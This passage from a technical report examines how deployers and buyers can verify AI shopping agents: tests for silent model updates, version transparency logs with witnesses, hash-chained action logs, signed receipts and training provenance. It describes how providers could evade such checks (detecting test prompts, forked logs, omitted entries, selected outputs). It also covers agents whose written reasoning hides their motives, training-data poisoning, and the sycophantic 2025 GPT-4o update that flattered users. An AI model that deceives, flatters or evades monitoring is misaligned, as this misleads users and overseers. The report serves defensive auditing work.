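false alarms a month on a model that never changes. The 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year, or about 0.07 a month. If that is the true rate, a deployer would get about a hundred false alarms for every real change. A single alarm at the 1% level would then be very weak evidence of an update, although it might sound like 99% certainty.

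The deployer could use a stricter significance level. At 0.007%, the chance of any false alarm in a month falls to about 5%, but small changes become harder to detect without more requests. The deployer could also wait for a second consecutive alarm. If the tests were independent, two false alarms in a row would occur about 0.07 times a month, or roughly once for every real change, and three in a row would be a hundred times rarer. A real update would keep triggering the test, provided the deployer always compared new replies with the same reference from before the update.

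Hourly tests aren't fully independent, however, because a busy afternoon can affect several in a row. Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change found with border inputs only if it lasted at least four days. That delay would be acceptable to a deployer checking whether last month's audit still applies, but too long for someone whose agent is about to place an order.

### Limits of testing from outside

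Many harmless changes alter a model's outputs, and these tests can't separate the effects of the weights, system prompt and harness. On one endpoint, Chauvin and colleagues saw the tokens change while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. But ignoring all small differences would be risky, because a new brand preference might produce only a small one.

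A provider can also recognise the tests, because few customers repeatedly send the letter "x" and ask for one token. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends suspected test questions to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some test prompts so that others can repeat the check, while keeping the rest secret and replacing them regularly. If only the secret prompts revealed a change, the provider might have adapted to the public ones. The secret prompts would also have to look like ordinary traffic and come from various accounts.

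Contracts can also restrict outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

A change that affects only certain requests is even harder to find. Fine-tuning usually alters the weights that produce every reply, so a test with the letter "x" can detect it. But if the provider sends only shopping requests to an altered model, or inserts "prefer partner sellers" only into orders above $100, the reply to "x" stays the same. The tester would have to send realistic orders for headphones, and the results would also vary with the shop's prices and stock. A fixed, invented catalogue would remove that variation but might be easier to recognise as a test.

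*AgentProv* (2026) tests how a model uses tools, which is closer to an agent's work. Models differ consistently in which tool they pick when several would do. Such a test could reveal that a shopping agent now runs on another model, but the agent could start to prefer different sellers without changing which tools it picks.

The buyer is also in a worse position than most of these testers, who sent requests directly to a model's endpoint. A shopping app may not let its users set the temperature, turn off memory or see log-probabilities. The deployer could monitor its provider for a few dollars a year, but the buyer would have to trust the deployer to report the results. This monitoring also wouldn't detect changes to the deployer's own prompt.

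Even strong evidence that a model has changed doesn't show why the provider changed it. The provider may have fixed a security flaw, cut its costs or begun to favour a sponsor. Finding out whether the new model treats buyers worse requires tests of loyalty. These tests are needed even when no change is detected, because the model may have favoured a sponsor from the first day.

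## Public commitments to model versions

By testing a model from outside, a deployer can detect that it has probably changed, but often days late and without learning which part changed. A provider could remove most of this guesswork by publishing in a transparency log a commitment to every version it runs. The buyer's phone would then block any service whose version was missing from the log, so the provider would have to make each update public or lose the buyer. The phone would still need attestation to confirm that the service runs the claimed version.

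### What a log entry contains

An entry for the shopping agent could look like this:

*e = (name, date, h(W), h(S), h(H))*

The last three items are commitments to the weights, the system prompt and the harness. If only *h(S)* differs from the previous entry, readers know that the company changed the prompt but not the weights. When the provider and deployer are different companies, each would log the parts it controls.

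Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers also disclose changes to safety filters, retrieval systems, routing rules, tool access and the amount of computing allowed per answer. All of these count as part of the harness here, so *h(H)* would change with any of them. But a new hash doesn't show whether the company fixed a bug or began sending shopping requests to a cheaper model. Each entry therefore also needs a short public description, though this is only a claim.

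### Inclusion and consistency proofs

The phone has to confirm that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. Suppose the log has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, about as many as a thousand deployers would produce in a year if each made three changes a day.

In a Merkle tree of this size, 20 steps separate an entry from the tree head. The phone hashes the entry, joins the result to the neighbouring hash, hashes the pair, and repeats this at each level. The log's operator supplies the 20 neighbouring hashes. At 32 bytes each, this inclusion proof takes up

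*20 × 32 = 640 bytes*

If the phone's final result equals the signed tree head, the entry is in the log. Downloading every entry's hash instead would take about 34 megabytes. Doubling the log's size adds only one hash to the proof.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has added entries without changing the old ones. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example in which a log grows from four entries to seven. The reader already has the old head, *k*. The operator sends a single hash, *l*, that covers the three new entries, and the reader checks that

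*Hash(k ‖ l) = new head*

The full protocol also puts a fixed prefix before the two hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, the check would fail. Most consistency proofs need more than one hash, but a proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries never needs more than 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda points out that an inclusion proof for a log of encryption keys doesn't show that an entry is the latest one. The same is true of a log of model versions, so a provider could serve last year's version, with a known security flaw, and still supply a valid proof. It could also log a special version for one buyer, which might go unnoticed among a million entries. To prevent this, someone has to run a monitor, a program that reads every entry and checks that each product has only one current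 version.

### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest log operator could show the buyer's phone a log that contains a biased version of the agent and show monitors another log without it. Both logs would pass every inclusion and consistency check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not prevent this, so users have to trust each log's operator.

Independent witnesses can reduce the need for that trust. A witness stores the latest head it has seen and countersigns a new one only if the operator proves that the two are consistent. This takes few resources because the witness does not store the whole log. In Valsorda's system, collecting the signatures adds less than a second to publishing a new head.

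Suppose there are *n* witnesses, the phone requires signatures from *p* of them, and monitors require *q*. If the operator shows the phone and the monitors conflicting heads, the number of witnesses that signed both is at least

*p + q − n*

An honest witness never signs two conflicting versions of a log, so an operator who wants signatures on both versions needs dishonest witnesses. Valsorda's keyserver requires two signatures out of three, so at least 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 witness must be dishonest. Valsorda's own company, Geomys, runs both the log and one of the three witnesses. In principle, a dishonest Geomys could show one version to the witness run by a Google team and another to the witness run by Mullvad, and countersign both itself. This hardly matters for a demonstration, but a phone that checks an AI provider should count only witnesses that the provider doesn't run. If the phone and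 the monitors each required four signatures out of five, the provider would have to corrupt at least three witnesses, and the service would keep working if one of the five went offline.

Witnesses don't judge the contents of log entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness couldn't tell whether the logged firmware was legitimate, so monitors still have to check that.

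### Web certificates and Apple's software log

Certificate Transparency applies these ideas to the certificates that prove a website's identity. Certificate authorities issue them, and a careless or dishonest authority could issue one to an impostor. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public logs, and browsers can refuse certificates that lack a log's signed timestamp. A website's owner can find a bad certificate in the log and have it revoked, though the log doesn't stop an authority from issuing one. The Go programming language is stricter, because its standard download command verifies an inclusion proof for every package.

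AI models have no equivalent of the website's owner, who knows which certificates are genuine. Nobody can tell from the hash of new weights whether they favour a sponsor. Auditors could use the log to see when to repeat their tests and which version each result applies to, but they would still have to do the testing.

Apple already runs a log of this kind for an AI service. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device encrypts a request only to machines whose attested software matches a release in the public log. Requests pass through a relay that hides the user's identity, which also makes it hard to steer one person to a special machine. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it or once the relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. A version could therefore run for up to 90 days before outsiders could inspect it. Apple gives code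 and model files the same integrity protection but mentions only code in its promise to log measurements, so it is unclear whether a change to the weights alone would appear in the log.

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of the hardware there, and attestation by at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. This partly answers the objection that Apple vouches for its own machines. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. Users can check the software version but can't choose it, because Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

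### Visibility, notice and continued access

A provider that logs its versions has promised only that every change will be visible. It could also promise to announce each change in advance, or to keep the old version available. These promises require different mechanisms:

| Promise | What the buyer's phone could do | What providers commonly offer now |
|---|---|---|
| Every change is visible | Refuse any version missing from the log | Dated model names and change logs |
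| The provider announces every change in advance | Refuse any version logged less than, say, 14 days ago | Advance notice when a model retires |
| The old version stays available | Refuse the new version, but not make the provider run the old one | Access until the retirement date |

The phone can enforce a notice period because witnesses can date their signatures, which prevents the provider from backdating an entry without their help. But no cryptographic tool can force a company to keep a server running, so continued access depends on a contract or a law.

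### Updates that need the user's consent

A TEE could give users some control over updates by tying their data to one version of the agent. Suppose the buyer's phone holds a secret *u*, and the approved version has the measurement *m*, which covers the weights, prompt and harness. The phone computes a key:

*k = KDF(u, m)*

*KDF* is a key derivation function, which turns a secret and some other data into an encryption key. The phone uses *k* to encrypt the agent's memory and the buyer's payment details, and releases *k* only to a machine that attests to *m*.

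When the provider installs a new version, the measurement changes to *m′* and the phone withholds *k*, so the new version can't read the buyer's history or pay for anything. If the buyer agrees to the update, the phone re-encrypts the data under a key derived from *m′*. *OpenPcc* has part of this mechanism. Its node creates a new key pair whenever it restarts, so restarted software can't read requests that a phone encrypted for the previous version.

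The measured program must also have no function that replaces the weights while it runs, such as the one exposed at NEAR AI. Withholding the key won't recover any of the buyer's data that the old version has already leaked to the provider.

Consent means little if the provider switches off the old version on the same day. A buyer in the middle of an order would probably approve the update without reading anything. Letting the buyer choose a reviewer, such as a consumer organisation, and having the phone accept any version that reviewer approves would be more useful. The provider would have to keep the old version running during the review.

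### Current version policies

All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored in August 2026 offer dated or otherwise versioned model names. Five of them document names that let customers stay on one version, but only two publish a full list of the versions that their general names currently point to. Eight keep change logs, which cover launches and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour. For example, the early November entries in OpenAI's *Changelog* announce a cybersecurity model, two image models and a telephone feature.

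None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. No provider gives outsiders a way to confirm that the version they are using is the one its safety report covers. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers request "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't show how these names correspond.

Replicate, a company that hosts models, comes closest to a public commitment. It identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. But Replicate itself reports the hash, so an evaluator still has to trust the company to run the matching files. Abraham and Bucknall therefore overstate what the hash can do when they conclude that an evaluator could use it to confirm that a served model is identical to the one tested.

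Since its Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic has used each model name for a single fixed version. But the prompt can change even when the name refers to fixed weights. Anthropic changed the prompt for Claude Opus 4 in its apps twice within eleven weeks of the model's release in 2025.

Providers mostly promise notice of a model's retirement, not of smaller changes. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice, on the page and by email. In an older version, Anthropic generally promised at least six months' notice, and when it launched a model, it named a date at least a year away until which the model would stay available.

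OpenAI promises to notify affected customers of model shutdowns by email and in its documentation. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, developers had 182 days to move off several image models that shut down on 1 December 2026, but earlier notices gave them 91 days for "chatgpt-4o-latest" and 60 for "codex-mini-latest". These notices go to deployers, so someone buying headphones through a shopping app would not receive them.

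Even a deployer that gets the notice may not know what will happen. OpenAI will shut down its August 2025 versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on 11 December 2026. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asks whether the general name "gpt-5-mini" will keep working after that date and which model it will point to.

The same model can also retire on different dates on different hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. This was not a silent update, and the delay helped deployers that needed the old model, but a deployer that read only Anthropic's schedule would have had the wrong date for Bedrock. Each host would need its own log entries for the models it serves, especially because hosts also add their own filters and may compress the weights.

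### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that a version log would have exposed. OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

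Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A log would have recorded new weights on Thursday, a new prompt on Sunday and the return of the old weights on Monday. Users who noticed a change in tone could have confirmed at once that the weights had changed. But the log wouldn't have shown that the model had become sycophantic, which OpenAI's evaluations had also missed.

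Asking users for consent might not have helped either, because the small group who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it. OpenAI gave their reaction more weight than the doubts of some expert testers. Continued access to the old version would have helped more, because users could have switched back themselves.

A phone that rejected every old version would have rejected the repair made by the rollback. The provider should therefore add a new entry whenever it restores an earlier version, and the phone should accept the version in the latest entry, even if that version is old.

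OpenAI promised afterwards to announce changes to ChatGPT's models, even subtle ones. Outsiders can't currently tell whether it has announced all of them. With a log, they could compare the entries with the announcements.

### Urgent patches

If every phone had rejected prompts less than 14 days old, OpenAI's Sunday patch would not have reached anyone until 11 May. A compulsory notice period therefore needs an exception that lets the provider log urgent changes and deploy them at once.

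A provider could abuse the exception by calling every update urgent, but the log would make these updates easy to count. The phone could also limit urgent patches, for example by accepting one that blocks a whole answer or order and tells the buyer, but rejecting one that rewrites answers or reorders products. The provider could still block orders from a sponsor's rivals, though buyers would see their orders fail. However, this limit would also have ruled out OpenAI's Sunday patch, which changed how the model answered. A better rule might allow any urgent change but make it expire after a few days unless a reviewer approved it.

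Notifying users of every small change would also overwhelm them with messages. Abraham and Bucknall suggest matching the obligation to the size of the change. A large shift in what a model can do or refuses to do would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the prompt would require a logged disclosure. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. A general threshold could miss a slight preference for one headphone brand, so any change concerning sellers or payment should probably require notice regardless of its size.

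### The cost of keeping old versions

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that this takes away models that users value and that researchers need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights for the long term, which is much cheaper than serving them. An auditor could later re-examine a preserved model with Anthropic's cooperation, but a user can't shop with it in the meantime.

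A rough estimate suggests that a minimal service would be affordable for a large provider. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on two servers with eight 80 GB GPUs each. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, running them all year costs

*16 × $3 × 8,760 ≈ $420,000*

Running ten old versions would cost about $4.2 million a year, before staff and maintenance. If many customers stayed on old versions, the provider would need more GPUs for each version, but those customers would also pay for their use. The fixed cost would be much harder for a small host with few customers to bear.

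Old versions also keep their flaws. A provider could reduce this problem by repairing the harness while leaving the weights and prompt alone, and the separate commitments in the log would show that only the harness had changed. But some flaws are in the weights, and a provider that finds a dangerous one has good reason to withdraw the model early. For ordinary updates, it could keep the previous version running for about 90 days, to give reviewers time to test the replacement and deployers time to leave if they didn't like the results.

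## Logs a user can verify

A buyer can use a log of model versions to check which weights, prompt and harness the shopping agent used on the day of an order, but not what the agent did with that order. A buyer who suspects that the deployer overcharged them or hid a cheaper pair needs a log of the agent's behaviour, and some reason to believe that the deployer hasn't changed the log or left anything out.

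### What the log has to contain

For the headphones purchase, a useful log would have at least these six entries, each with a time:

| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| *e₁* | The buyer's request, and the versions of the weights, prompt and harness |
| *e₂* | The agent's search query to the shop |
| *e₃* | The shop's results as they arrived: pair A at $119, pair B at $139 |
| *e₄* | The full text that the model received next, and its output, an order for pair B |
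| *e₅* | The order sent to the shop, and the shop's reply with the price charged |
| *e₆* | The message the buyer received |

The search results appear in *e₃* and again inside *e₄* because the harness can change the list before the model receives it. The price also appears twice because the shop may have charged $129 while the message gave $139. Re-running the model would also require the sampling settings and random seed.

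### Chaining the entries together

The deployer can link the entries in a hash chain. It starts from a fixed value *h₀* and computes, for each entry,

*hᵢ = Hash(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)*

The value *h₁* depends on the first entry, *h₂* on *h₁* and the second entry, and so on, so *h₆* depends on all six entries. Suppose the deployer sends *h₆* to the buyer's phone with the final message, and a week later deletes pair A from *e₃*. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a different *h₃*, which changes every later value, so the new *h₆* doesn't match the one on the phone.

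The copy on the phone is essential because the deployer holds every entry. Without that copy, the deployer could edit *e₃*, quickly recompute the four hashes from *h₃* onward and present a chain that links correctly. It could also drop *e₅* and *e₆* and present the first four entries as the whole log, because *h₁* to *h₄* would still be correct.

The phone's copy doesn't help the user detect an entry that the deployer never wrote. The six entries would still link correctly if the harness had searched a second, cheaper shop without logging the search, or if one entry had been false from the start. The deployer could also edit *e₃* before sending *h₆*. Sending each hash as soon as its entry exists leaves less time for such edits, and all six hashes take up only 192 bytes.

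Guan uses the same construction for a single reply that arrives in pieces. The chain's starting value includes a hash of the request, so nobody can attach the reply to a different request. The provider signs the final value and can also sign checkpoints. If the reply stops after a checkpoint, the client knows that the text so far is genuine and that the rest is missing. This would expose a gateway that cut off a sentence about pair A, but not a provider that shortened the reply before signing it.

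### Who signs each record

A log that the deployer writes and signs is only the deployer's claim. Grigor and colleagues cite cases of developers impersonating their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. Other parties to the purchase can supply better evidence, and proposals for such records differ mainly in who signs them.

In Guan's scheme, AEX, the provider usually signs each request together with its response. The signature can reveal some tampering by a gateway, but it doesn't rule out hidden prompts or prove which weights ran. The client can list fields that must be absent from the request, so if a gateway silently adds one, the signed request won't match the one the client sent. A gateway with a legitimate reason to rewrite a request signs a receipt for the change. The client then knows who changed the request, but not whether the change was reasonable. In tests on a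 simulator with no real model, checking took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds.

VET, a framework by Grigor and colleagues, treats the company that runs the agent as the adversary. Its notary can sign a commitment to the harness's conversation with the shop without reading it, just as it can for the harness's conversation with the provider. The buyer can then confirm what the shop's server sent. Shops have little reason to issue receipts, but this method doesn't require them to sign anything or change their systems.

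The notary slows the agent down more as the conversation grows. A call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds without a notary and 2.5 seconds with one, rising to 6.6 seconds by the 32nd call. A proxy inside a TEE added at most about 20% to the time of each call, but it handles readable text, so Grigor and colleagues recommend it for data that isn't sensitive. They built a trading agent that used the proxy for public market prices and the notary for its calls to the model, and each decision took 5.8 seconds. A shopping agent could use the same split, with the proxy for product listings.

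*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a receipt that a program inside a TEE signs after each model call. The receipt contains hashes of the weights, the request, the response and the hardware's attestation, plus the time and a sequence number. It gives the buyer evidence of which weights ran, provided the program hashes the weights it actually uses. Each receipt covers one call, and the paper leaves linking several calls to later versions.

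*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) describes a simpler receipt that needs no TEE and records whether a company's filter allowed or blocked a request. Chueayen acknowledges that the receipt doesn't prove when it was signed, because the signer chooses the timestamp. It also doesn't prove that the named model ran or that the signer recorded every decision.

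Tsyrulnikov's and Chueayen's documents are both Internet-Drafts, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force as personal proposals. They are not standards, and each expires after at most six months unless its author replaces it.

Gateways need records of their own because they choose which provider receives a request. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) cites a study of 428 such intermediaries that found some inserting malicious code into tool calls. In Wang and Tian's design, the client's request comes with a contract that lists the permitted providers and models and the failures that justify switching to a fallback. A program inside a TEE enforces the contract and signs a record of every attempt, the provider's reported token counts and the resulting charge. When Wang and Tian deleted a failed first attempt from a record, so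 that the fallback looked like the first choice, the client's check rejected the record.

This added 0.442 milliseconds of latency at the 95th percentile when requests ran one at a time. The gateway's peak throughput was 78.9% of an ordinary gateway's. Wang and Tian took both measurements outside a TEE, and ran only 30 live requests inside one. The record identifies the provider's endpoint and the model name, but not the weights used.

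A set of records can also be wrong even when each record is genuine. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gateway that bills one model call twice and leaves out another. An auditor who checks each receipt and adds up the charges would find nothing wrong. In the paper's system, TokenProv, the harness and the gateway both sign a record of each call that passes between them, and each keeps a copy. The gateway and the provider do the same. The auditor then requires exactly one receipt for every call that a provider is known to have accepted.

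TokenProv added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to requests that each involved eight model calls and took about 19 seconds in total on the smallest model. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds that carried valid signatures. These tests relied on the provider's signature for the token counts. Du and colleagues separately timed cryptographic proofs, which covered the billing arithmetic but not the model's computation.

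| Record | Who signs | What a valid signature shows | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan's AEX | The provider, or a trusted gateway | The signer linked this response to this request | The signer |
| Grigor and colleagues' notarised transcript | An independent notary | This server sent these bytes | The server, or a dishonest notary |
| Tsyrulnikov's receipt | A program in a TEE | The program reported these weights, this input and this output | Anyone who defeats the TEE or exploits a flaw in the program |
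| Chueayen's receipt | The company that runs the filter | The company stands by this decision | That company |
| Wang and Tian's record | A gateway program in a TEE | The route and charge followed the contract | Anyone who defeats the TEE; the provider, for token counts |
| Du and colleagues' handoff | Both parties to the handoff | Both parties agreed that this call passed between them | The two parties together |

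### Tracing the cheaper pair

Suppose the final message mentioned only pair B at $139, and the buyer later learns that pair A was on sale for $119. The buyer already has the final message on their phone. To find out at which step pair A disappeared, they also need the shop's results, signed by a notary, and the model's input and output, signed by the provider.

| Shop's results | Model's input | Model's output | Likely explanation |
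|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A listed | Pair A missing | Orders pair B | The harness removed the cheaper offer |
| Pair A listed | Pair A listed | Orders pair B | The model received the offer and passed it over |
| Pair A listed | Pair A listed | Orders pair A | The harness or a gateway changed the order afterwards |
| Pair A missing | Pair A missing | Orders pair B | The shop withheld pair A, or the query excluded it |

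The first row is the clearest proof of suppression. The notary's signature prevents the deployer from denying that the shop offered pair A, and the provider's signature prevents the deployer from claiming that the model considered the offer. The buyer would still have to rule out an innocent cause, such as a harness that passes on only the first ten results. The buyer might be able to do this by checking the published harness code.

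In the second row, the agent saw the cheaper offer and didn't mention it. This alone doesn't prove disloyalty, because pair A may have had poor reviews. The buyer would need to read the instructions in *e₄* to see whether any favoured pair B's brand.

For the last row, the buyer can check the query in *e₂*. A search for headphones between $130 and $150 would have excluded pair A, even though the buyer only set an upper limit. If the query was neutral, the buyer can't tell from the log whether the shop treated the agent differently from other visitors, and would need a copy of the shop's public page from the same time to compare.

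The deployer has two ways to weaken this evidence. The notary method lets it reveal only parts of a transcript, so it could black out the line about pair A. Product listings are public, so a buyer can reasonably treat any gap in them as suspicious. The deployer could also run the search several times and reveal only a result from when pair A was out of stock. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a deployer can select among outputs and reuse old proofs. They suggest trusted timestamps, which would prevent it from reusing proofs but not from selecting outputs.

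### Finding entries that nobody wrote

Sequence numbers reveal some omissions. A buyer who receives Tsyrulnikov's receipts numbered 1, 2 and 4 can tell that number 3 is missing. But the numbering resets whenever the program restarts, so an operator could discard the last few receipts before a restart without leaving a gap.

Chueayen concludes that detecting omissions requires a record that the signer doesn't produce. For purchases, users have their card statements, which would show an order even if the log left it out. They have no such record of the agent's searches or of the messages it sends to advertisers.

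Du and colleagues' handoffs provide a second record of model calls, unless the two sides of a handoff collude to hide them. The auditor rejected all 500 trials in which the gateway and provider colluded, because the harness's copy didn't match theirs. But it accepted all 500 trials in which the harness and gateway colluded to hide calls. This is a serious limitation for a shopping app, where one company may well run both the harness and the gateway.

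Whoever runs the gateway can always discard a record, so Wang and Tian don't promise a complete log. They recommend that clients wait for the signed record before doing anything irreversible. A buyer's phone, for example, could hold payment until the log arrives. A deployer that withheld the log would then lose the sale, but it could still deliver a log that omits a search or message.

The most complete solution is an attested harness that logs each action before carrying it out and has no other route to the network. An auditor could then confirm that the log is complete by reading the code, which would be manageable for a small harness. The result would still depend on the TEE, and attackers have got past TEEs in several ways.

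### Keeping the log

A deployer that holds the only copy of a log can lose it. The hash on the buyer's phone would prove that the log existed, but the buyer couldn't recover the entries from it. In Du and colleagues' system, if a company fails to produce its records by the deadline, the audit counts as incomplete rather than as evidence of fraud. That's fair to a company whose disk failed, but a dishonest company could avoid a finding of fraud by deliberately missing the deadline. A contract could require disputes to be resolved in the buyer's favour when the company can't produce a log it promised to keep.

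Giving the buyer a full copy of the evidence would be simpler. Du and colleagues' evidence is about 140 KiB per request, less than a typical phone photo. A deployer with a million purchases a day would accumulate about 26 terabytes in six months. Storing that would cost about $525 a month at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month.

Some of the evidence is private, including the buyer's request and perhaps the deployer's prompt. Hashing the text may not hide it, because an outsider can hash guesses at a short request or system prompt until one matches. A thousand product types and a thousand price limits give only a million possible requests of the form "Buy the best over-ear headphones under $150", and an ordinary computer can hash them all in about a second. Chueayen therefore tells companies to treat request hashes as potentially personal data.

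Commitments prevent this guessing. If the chain contains only commitments, the deployer can also delete an entry without breaking the chain. It erases the text and its random number but keeps the commitment, so every later hash can still be verified. The buyer could have a search for medical products erased and still use the rest of the log in a dispute.

Keeping receipts for years creates a different problem for signatures. Someone who steals the deployer's key in 2029 can sign a false receipt and date it 2026. Chueayen notes that nobody can distinguish such a forgery from a genuine receipt by looking at the receipt alone. The deployer can protect its old records by regularly publishing their latest hash in a public log with independent witnesses. The thief can't have forged any record covered by a hash published before the theft.

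### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. A change to the weights could count as a substantial modification, so these logs might eventually help document some silent updates.

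The duty doesn't apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). Companies will have to keep the logs for at least six months (*EU AI Act Article 12 delay*, 2026).

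The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026. The record-keeping section of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) covers what counts as an event, but companies can't yet rely on it as a standard because it is still a draft open for comment.

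These rules probably won't help the headphones buyer even after 2027, because an ordinary shopping agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. Article 12 also doesn't require hash chains or outside signatures, and it gives users no right to see the log. A deployer could comply by keeping an ordinary file it can edit.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

A log of events can show that the model received pair A's price and ordered pair B, but not why. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not describe what determined the choice. The model generates its reasoning in the same way as its answer, so training or a hidden instruction can shape both. If the provider signs the reasoning along with the reply, the signature records only the provider's claim that the model wrote that text.

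The agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping, because an admission is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose an agent that favours a sponsor mentions the sponsorship in its written reasoning 20% of the time, and an unbiased agent does so 1% of the time. The biased agent is then 20 times as likely to mention it. But the two agents leave it out at similar rates, 80% and 99%, so an omission gives the buyer little evidence either way.

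Providers often withhold an agent's reasoning from users. Du and colleagues' system can help a user check a bill for hidden reasoning tokens, but it doesn't reveal what the tokens contained. A provider could make a cryptographic commitment to the hidden text when the agent generates it, then open the commitment to an auditor in a dispute. This would prevent the provider from substituting a more innocent explanation later, but the auditor would still have to find out whether the agent acted for the reasons stated in the text.

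## Evidence about how the model was trained

A complete log might show that the agent had neutral instructions, received the listing for pair A at $119 and still ordered pair B. The preference for pair B could then have come from training, months before the purchase. To check, the buyer would need evidence of the model's training lineage, meaning the data, code and earlier models it came from.

Training changes the weights in many small steps, each of this form:

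*(Wᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = T(Wᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)*

Here *Wᵢ* is the weights before step *i*, and *dᵢ* is the batch of data for that step. The optimiser's state, *sᵢ*, consists of running averages that affect how far the weights move. *T* is the training code, including the objective that training rewards. The run starts from *W₀* and ends with *W_N*.

### Four claims about a training run

| Claim | What has to be true | What a false claim could hide |
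|---|---|---|
| The agent comes from a named base model | *W₀* matches that model's published hash | A start from a cheaper or less tested model |
| The provider used certain data | The data appear in some batch *dᵢ* | "Independent reviews" that it never used |
| The provider did not use certain data or objectives | No *dᵢ* contains them, and *T* doesn't reward them | Paid reviews of pair B, or a reward for selling it |
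| Nobody trained the model afterwards | *W_N* are the weights that answered the buyer | A short fine-tune on a sponsor's material |

With a trustworthy record of the run, a verifier can check the claims about the base model and later training just by comparing hashes. Even a brief fine-tune changes some weights, so the hash of the weights in service would no longer match that of *W_N*. The claims about data are harder to establish, especially the claim that something was left out.

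### Why exclusion is harder to prove

A provider that commits to 15 million training documents in a Merkle tree can prove that one of them is in the tree by supplying 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. If it sorted the documents by hash before building the tree, it can also prove that an exact file is absent by showing the two neighbours between which the file would have to lie. This takes about twice as much data.

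But that proof covers only one exact file. If the provider changed a comma in a paid review of pair B and trained the model on the new version, the proof that the original is absent would still be valid. The buyer cares about any paid promotion of pair B, and a hash can't identify text by its meaning.

The list must also be complete, because an exclusion claim covers every step of the run, while an inclusion claim needs only one example. If the provider trained on a document that it never listed, every exclusion proof would still pass.

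Training objectives written in code are easier to check than training data, because the code is short enough to read. But many developers use a second model to score the answers of the model being trained. The objective is then partly in the second model's weights, so that model also needs a record of how it was trained.

### Signed provenance records

The simplest evidence is a chain of signed statements. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft that was due to expire on 2 October 2026, proposes one that runs from the training data to each answer. The provider signs a record with the Merkle root of its data, then a record with the hash of the weights and the hash of the data record. Further records cover any compressed copy of the model and each deployment. Each deployment's key signs its answers. Someone who doubts an answer can follow the hashes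 back to the data.

This chain doesn't show that training on those data produced those weights. A provider could train on a sponsor's reviews, leave them out of the tree and sign the rest. The draft's example record also lists all documents as licensed and includes a screening result of no poisoned documents (ones planted to manipulate the model), but these are the signer's own claims. The chain does let a deployer detect whether the weights were altered on the way to a host. It also prevents the provider from quietly replacing its list of data if a court later asks for it.

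Even if the list is honest, an auditor would have to read many documents to find poisoned ones. Sharif cites research showing that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise a language model of any size. The example record covers 15 million documents, so 250 would be one in 60,000. An auditor who read 300 documents at random would have a 0.5% chance of finding at least one poisoned document, and would need to read about 180,000 for a 95% chance.

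### Training inside a TEE

A TEE can provide the missing evidence that links the data to the weights. The provider runs the training program inside it, and the hardware signs the program's measurement together with hashes of the starting weights, the data and the final weights. If the program rejects any document outside the committed list, unlisted reviews can't be used in training. If the TEE that serves the model attests to the same final hash, this shows that nobody trained the model further.

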